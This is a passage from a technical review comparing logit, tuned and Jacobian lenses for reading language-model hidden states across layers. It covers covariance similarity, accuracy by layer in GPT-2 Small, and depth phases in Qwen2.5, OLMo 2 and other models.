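| Similarity of two layers' covariance matrices | Changes in the directions along which states vary | Constant offsets, sign flips, and rotations among directions of equal variance |
| Extra loss from using one layer's translator on another layer | Changes in encoding that matter for reading out words | Whether the other layer encodes things differently or just contains less |
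| Accuracy gap between the logit lens and the tuned lens | Content that an affine map can read and the output step can't | Content that an affine map can't read either |
| Cosine between two lenses' directions for the same word | Whether the lenses read words along similar directions | Constant offsets, and how much real states use those directions |
| Agreement between two lenses' word probabilities | Whether the lenses give the same answer | Whether that answer reflects what the state contains |

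### Covariance between layers

A layer's covariance matrix lists how much each coordinate of the residual stream varies from token to token, and how each pair of coordinates varies together. To compare layers, Belrose and colleagues treated two such matrices, A and B, as long lists of numbers and took the cosine between them, known as the Frobenius cosine:

similarity = sum of A(i,j) B(i,j) / √[ sum of A(i,j)² × sum of B(i,j)² ]

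The sums run over all pairs of coordinates i and j. The division cancels any overall difference in the length of the states. Suppose a state has two independent coordinates with variances 4 and 1. If later layers rotate every state by 90 degrees, the variances become 1 and 4, and the similarity drops to 8/17, or 0.47.

If the two variances are equal, the same rotation leaves the covariance unchanged and the similarity stays at 1. The similarity also stays at 1 if the sign of every state is flipped, even though this reverses the ranking of the words. Covariance doesn't depend on the average state, so it doesn't capture the constant offset that gave the tuned lens its whole advantage in the early layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The similarity also falls whenever a layer adds information along a new direction, even if all the old information stays where it was.

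Outlier dimensions distort the measure. Suppose the rotated example has a third coordinate with a variance of 10,000 in both layers. The similarity rises from 0.47 to 0.9999999, which hides the rotation. If that coordinate instead has a variance of 1 in the earlier layer and 10,000 in the later one, the similarity is 0.24 even when the first two coordinates haven't changed. Something like this happens in Pythia 12B once its two outlier dimensions appear at layer 4. After removing them, Belrose and colleagues found that similarity fell smoothly as the distance between layers grew.

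The covariance of the last layer often differs sharply from that of the layers before it. Belrose and colleagues take this as a sign that the logit lens may misinterpret earlier states, but some of the change could come from how researchers collect the states. In *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026), the last-layer states had already passed through the final LayerNorm. The paper gives this as the likely reason for a drop in cosine similarity at the last layer, which was clearest in a Pythia model. If the Pythia 12B states were also normalised, part of the change in covariance is an artefact.

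### Using one layer's translator on another

Similar covariance between two layers is useful here only if it means the same readout works for both. Belrose and colleagues tested this by applying the translator fitted to one layer of Pythia 12B to the states of another. The transfer penalty is the resulting increase in cross-entropy over the translator's loss on its own layer. Penalties were low overall, and lowest between nearby layers.

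Across pairs of layers, the penalty had a Spearman correlation of −0.78 with covariance similarity, so pairs with similar covariance tended to have low penalties. This is some evidence that covariance captures the differences between layers that affect readouts. But nearby layers are more alike than distant ones on almost any measure, which would produce a strong correlation by itself. Comparing only pairs the same number of layers apart would be a better test.

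The penalty is also larger when a translator from layer 5 or later, where the outlier dimensions are present, is used on a layer without them than in the reverse case. Belrose and colleagues describe this asymmetry in terms of the outliers, but the definition of the penalty probably contributes. Suppose the translator for layer 20 has a loss of 3 nats on its own layer, and the best translator for layer 3 has a loss of 5 because the state there contains less information. Even if the layer 20 translator matched the best translator on layer 3, its penalty would be 2 nats. A translator moved from layer 3 to layer 20 has no such built-in penalty. The layers without the outliers are all early ones, so we would expect some asymmetry in this direction anyway.

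### Accuracy by layer

*Darkness Visible* gives the accuracy of both lenses at each of GPT-2 Small's 12 layers on Wikipedia text. The table shows how often each lens's top word was the actual next token. Layers are numbered from 0, and the last column divides the logit lens's accuracy by the tuned lens's.

| State read after | Logit lens | Tuned lens | Gap in points | Logit lens as share of tuned lens |
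|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.7% | 3.5% | 2.8 | 20% |
| Layer 0 | 3.0% | 9.0% | 6.0 | 33% |
| Layer 1 | 3.9% | 9.7% | 5.8 | 40% |
| Layer 2 | 3.9% | 10.7% | 6.7 | 36% |
| Layer 3 | 5.0% | 11.7% | 6.6 | 43% |
| Layer 4 | 5.9% | 12.6% | 6.7 | 47% |
| Layer 5 | 8.6% | 16.2% | 7.6 | 53% |
| Layer 6 | 10.8% | 19.0% | 8.2 | 57% |
| Layer 7 | 17.0% | 24.6% | 7.6 | 69% |
| Layer 8 | 22.7% | 29.7% | 6.9 | 76% |
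| Layer 9 | 29.5% | 34.9% | 5.4 | 85% |
| Layer 10 | 34.4% | 37.3% | 2.9 | 92% |
| Layer 11 | 39.0% | 39.0% | 0.0 | 100% |

The gap widens to 8.2 percentage points after layer 6, then narrows to 2.9 after layer 10 and to zero at the end. But with almost every layer, the logit lens recovers a larger share of the fitted lens's accuracy. Later states contain more information that a lens could read, so the logit lens can miss more of it in absolute terms while missing a smaller fraction. The fraction better indicates how well the states fit the output layer, while the gap in points measures how much accuracy a fitted lens would add.

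The table also lets us roughly separate better predictions from better readability. Between layers 6 and 10, the logit lens gains 23.6 points and the tuned lens gains 18.3, so most of the logit lens's improvement comes from states that predict the next word better under either readout. In layer 11, the logit lens gains 4.6 points and the tuned lens only 1.7, so nearly two thirds of the logit lens's apparent improvement comes from the narrowing gap between the two lenses. The last layer of GPT-2 Small mostly makes already readable predictions available to the output step rather than adding new ones.

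The comparison is less trustworthy near the input, because some of the 6-point gap after layer 0 may come from the tuned lens's constant term, which can favour common words.

### When the lenses start to agree

Gurnee and colleagues compared three lenses at each layer of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their layer numbers look like percentages of depth, and *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reads them that way. They measured the average cosine between two lenses' directions for the same word. They also ran the lenses on ordinary text and compared their probabilities, using a symmetric version of KL divergence and the share of positions where the top words match.

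In the first third of the network, the Jacobian lens's directions are nearly perpendicular to the logit lens's, and the top words almost never match. Between layers 38 and 58, the average cosine rises to around 0.7, but the top words still rarely match and the KL divergence between the readouts stays near its peak. From about layer 62 to layer 92, the divergence falls steadily and the top words begin to match. The tuned lens still differs from both because it already gives the model's eventual output, while the other two give intermediate concepts. In the last few layers, the cosines between all three lenses approach 1 and their readouts become the same.

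The readouts would lag because the directions have to become very similar before the top words regularly match. At a cosine of 0.7, an angle of about 45 degrees, about half of each direction's squared length is unshared. For a state pointing in a random direction, a word's scores under the two lenses would then have a correlation of about 0.7. With 50,000 words whose scores vary independently, two rankings with that correlation would have the same top word only about 5% of the time. An offset that affects one lens's readouts more than the other's would delay agreement further without changing the average cosine.

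*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* notes that the Jacobian at the last layer is the identity matrix, so the Jacobian lens and the logit lens give the same readout there. For Sonnet 4.5, the default lens targets the second-to-last layer, so the two coincide one layer earlier. Because this agreement is guaranteed, the informative result is how far into the network the two lenses continue to differ.

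*Model Internals Speak Volumes* (2026) also found considerable differences between the Jacobian lens and the logit lens. It used both to compute a per-token score called loudness at selected layers of GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The two versions of the score had Spearman correlations of only 0.32 to 0.60, so they identified different tokens as the loudest. In the Qwen model, the logit-lens version hardly changed with depth up to layer 33.

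### Three phases in Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2

Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, used the translators to divide the network into stages. They fitted tuned lenses to eight models from the Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2 families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, and wrote each translator's matrix as I + A(l). The identity I alone would give the logit lens, up to a constant, so A(l) is the correction. They found the directions in the state that A(l) changes most and measured how closely these matched from one layer to the next, on a scale from 0 (perpendicular) to 1 (the same).

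On average, the match rises over the first 20% of the network's depth, stays roughly level for the next 59% and falls over the last 21%. The logit lens ranks the model's final top word first at about 1% of positions in the first phase, 3% to 10% in the second and 30% to 50% in the third. The tuned lens does so at about 35% of positions by the end of the first phase and 56% in the second, so the logit lens misses most of what an affine map can recover through most of the depth.

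In the third phase, the layers' updates become up to ten times larger, and in seven of the eight models they also concentrate on fewer directions. Lombardo and colleagues interpret this as the network writing the winning word in the form that the unembedding requires. They argue that in the long second phase, the network narrows down a set of candidates that the first phase put in place.

The evidence for exactly three phases is weaker than the evidence for the late change. The procedure places one boundary in each half of the network, so it would return three phases for almost any profile. Lombardo and colleagues do show that single-peaked curves fit the profiles well, but the fall at the end might come from noise. As the logit lens becomes accurate, A(l) has less to correct and should shrink towards zero. The leading directions of a near-zero matrix are mostly noise, so they could differ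 between neighbouring layers even if the encoding had stopped changing. The measure ignores the size of A(l), so it can't rule this out. The logit lens's accuracy and the growth of the updates don't depend on A(l), so they are better evidence that something changes late. The study also didn't alter the states experimentally, so the account of narrowing down candidates remains an interpretation.

Other studies find boundaries in broadly similar places. Lys and colleagues decoded one article with Gemma-2-2B and found mostly the current word in layers 0 to 6 of 26, little that was meaningful in the middle layers, and the next word or something close to it from layer 21. The corresponding changes in Sonnet 4.5 come later, at about 38% and 92% of its depth. These boundaries come from different measurements, so they are only loosely comparable.

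### Gradual turning and late writing

The states can drift gradually while their readability jumps late, because the output step is insensitive to much of what changes in the middle layers. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) tracked the directions of mathematical concepts through four models. A concept's directions in two adjacent layers had a cosine of 0.88 to 0.90, a turn of about 27 degrees. Control pseudo-concepts turned just as much, so the turning is a general property of the residual stream.

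The concepts mostly turned together, and the similarities among them correlated at 0.98 to 0.99 between layers. A single map that preserves lengths and angles, fitted on three quarters of the concepts, predicted the rest four layers later with a cosine of 0.79 to 0.91, compared with 0.58 to 0.79 when assuming no change. The study used the same texts at every layer, so shared noise may inflate these figures.

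The four-layer cosines correspond to angles between 38 and 54 degrees, much less than the 108 degrees that four 27-degree turns would produce if they all went the same way. This is roughly what we would expect if each layer turned the state in a new direction, since the cosine of 27 degrees is 0.89, and 0.89 to the fourth power is 0.63, or about 51 degrees. Turning in new directions changes the encoding steadily without bringing it any closer to the output coordinates.

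*Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) reports large turns in concept directions across a much wider sample of 29 models and 17 concepts. It compared each concept's direction at the start and end of the layers in which the concept takes shape, and found an average cosine of 0.285, which corresponds to an angle of about 73 degrees. This figure depends on how the method divides the layers, because a direction can turn more over a longer stretch.

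*Off-Axis, On Purpose* (Oskin, 2026) found that the answer reaches the output direction mainly by addition rather than through this turning, in 12-layer models of GPT-2 Small's size trained from several random seeds. The rotation that best maps the states before the answer appears to the states after it captured only 38% of the change. The states also grew 1.74 times longer, which no rotation can do. As a check, Oskin inserted a fixed rotation between two layers of a network, and the same method captured 100% of it.

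The word that the model eventually predicted took the top rank for good late in the network, at layer 9.2 on average. For 39% of positions, this happened only in the final layer. Oskin also measured the angle between each component's effect on the logits and the model's final logits. For attention, the angle stayed between 75 and 96 degrees at every layer. For the MLPs, it stayed near 85 degrees through most of the network, then fell to about 55 degrees over the last four layers.

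This might seem to contradict the evidence that early states already contain concepts in other coordinates. It doesn't, because a layer can copy information as well as move it. In the earlier example, a layer moved the evidence for "cat" from u to w, the perpendicular direction that the unembedding reads. It could instead compute

F(h) = (h · u) w

which writes the evidence along w and leaves the original in place. A state of 3u becomes 3u + 3w, which is 1.41 times as long and at 45 degrees to where it started. The information was there all along, in the wrong coordinates, and yet the answer arrived by addition. Oskin notes that no decoder can distinguish an answer built by addition from one turned into place, because the finished state is the same.

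A late update can change the predicted probabilities sharply while changing the state's direction only modestly. Suppose the two-word network's state is (0.2, 0.4, 5), where the unembedding ignores the third coordinate. The logit lens gives A a probability of 48%. Earlier layers could have changed the third coordinate in many ways without this readout showing what it contained. If the last layer adds (4, 0, 0), the probability of A rises to 73%, though the cosine between the old and new states is still 0.79. The sudden drop in fitted temperature at full depth, found in the recurrent model Sona, would be consistent with a late change of this kind.

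Oskin also suggests a reason for keeping content away from the output directions. Attention averages information from many positions, so if that information lay along the output directions, predictions for different positions would blur together. He took the vectors that attention averages and rotated them 10 degrees towards the output directions, which did 64 times as much damage as a random rotation of the same size. When each position kept its own rotated vector, with no averaging, the ratio fell to 1.05. This is good evidence that his trained models depend on the separation. But he also trained models to make every layer readable by the output step, and they matched the ordinary ones on perplexity and two language benchmarks, so a model can apparently learn to do without the separation, at least at this size.

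### How much depends on the model

The late rise is common, but its timing varies. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* applied the logit lens to tasks such as arithmetic and analogies. In Gemma-2-2B, accuracy was zero on all five tasks through layer 15 and rose steeply between layers 18 and 24 of 26. In Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, it peaked between layers 25 and 31 of 32, and in Qwen2.5-7B at layer 25 or 26 of 28. On sequences such as days of the week, a small neural network fitted to Gemma's states was already 91% accurate at layer 5. In the same study, the rise came two to five layers earlier with a tuned lens, so an affine correction recovers only part of the information already in the early states.

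On sequences, Gemma's best layer reached 71.1%, while the model itself scored 77.8%. A true last-layer readout would have matched the model, so what the study treats as the final-layer readout must differ from the model's output. It may leave out the last layer's update or apply the final normalisation twice. It is worth checking that the last readout reproduces the model's own predictions before drawing conclusions from a sudden change at the end of a network.

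How the mismatch shrinks depends a good deal on the model family. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) applied the logit lens to 50 models and measured the KL divergence between the readouts of adjacent layers. Models of the same type had similar profiles from layer to layer. The median divergence between adjacent layers was 3.0 bits per byte of text, higher than the 2.2 bits between the final outputs of models of different types. The cosine between Jacobian-lens and logit-lens directions also varies between models. It was only 0.31 at layer 20 of 34 in Gemma-3-4B, while it reaches about 0.7 at a similar relative depth in Sonnet 4.5.

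Model depth also matters, but the last phase may not lengthen in proportion to it. Lombardo and colleagues found that most of the extra layers in larger models fall in the middle phase. In Qwen2.5, the last phase has about the same number of layers at every model depth, and in OLMo 2 it gains about one for every nine layers added. If the last phase took eight layers, it would fill 29% of a 28-layer model but only 13% of a 64-layer one. The change in the deeper model would then look more abrupt on a plot of relative depth, even if the final layers worked the same way. However, the entropy profiles described earlier lined up by relative depth within each family, which suggests that the last phase does grow in proportion. Each family has at most four model sizes, which is too few to settle the question.

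The depth at which a prediction becomes readable also varies from word to word. In GPT-2 Small, "Lincoln" is already the top word after "Abraham" at the first layer, while "second", at the end of a statement of the speed of light, becomes the top word only at the last layer. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* used the tuned lens and found that function words and punctuation generally appear earlier than nouns and verbs. In answers of several tokens, such as "New York City", the first token typically appears much later than the rest. An average over all tokens can therefore look smoother than the changes at any one position. Readouts can also get worse with depth. In GPT-2 Small, 47% of tokens were correct at some depth under the tuned lens, but only 39% were correct at the end, so about 8% were correct at an earlier layer but not at the last.

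Training can change the profile even when the architecture stays the same. In Oskin's models, training for readability at every layer reduced the number of directions that the early-phase states effectively used from about 25 to 14, without a visible effect on benchmark scores. The random seed affects which directions a model uses. After Oskin aligned two ordinary models by their output directions, their concept directions in earlier layers were about 90 degrees apart, as randomly chosen directions would be. Both models became readable in late layers, but a correction fitted to one model's early layers would not have worked on the other.
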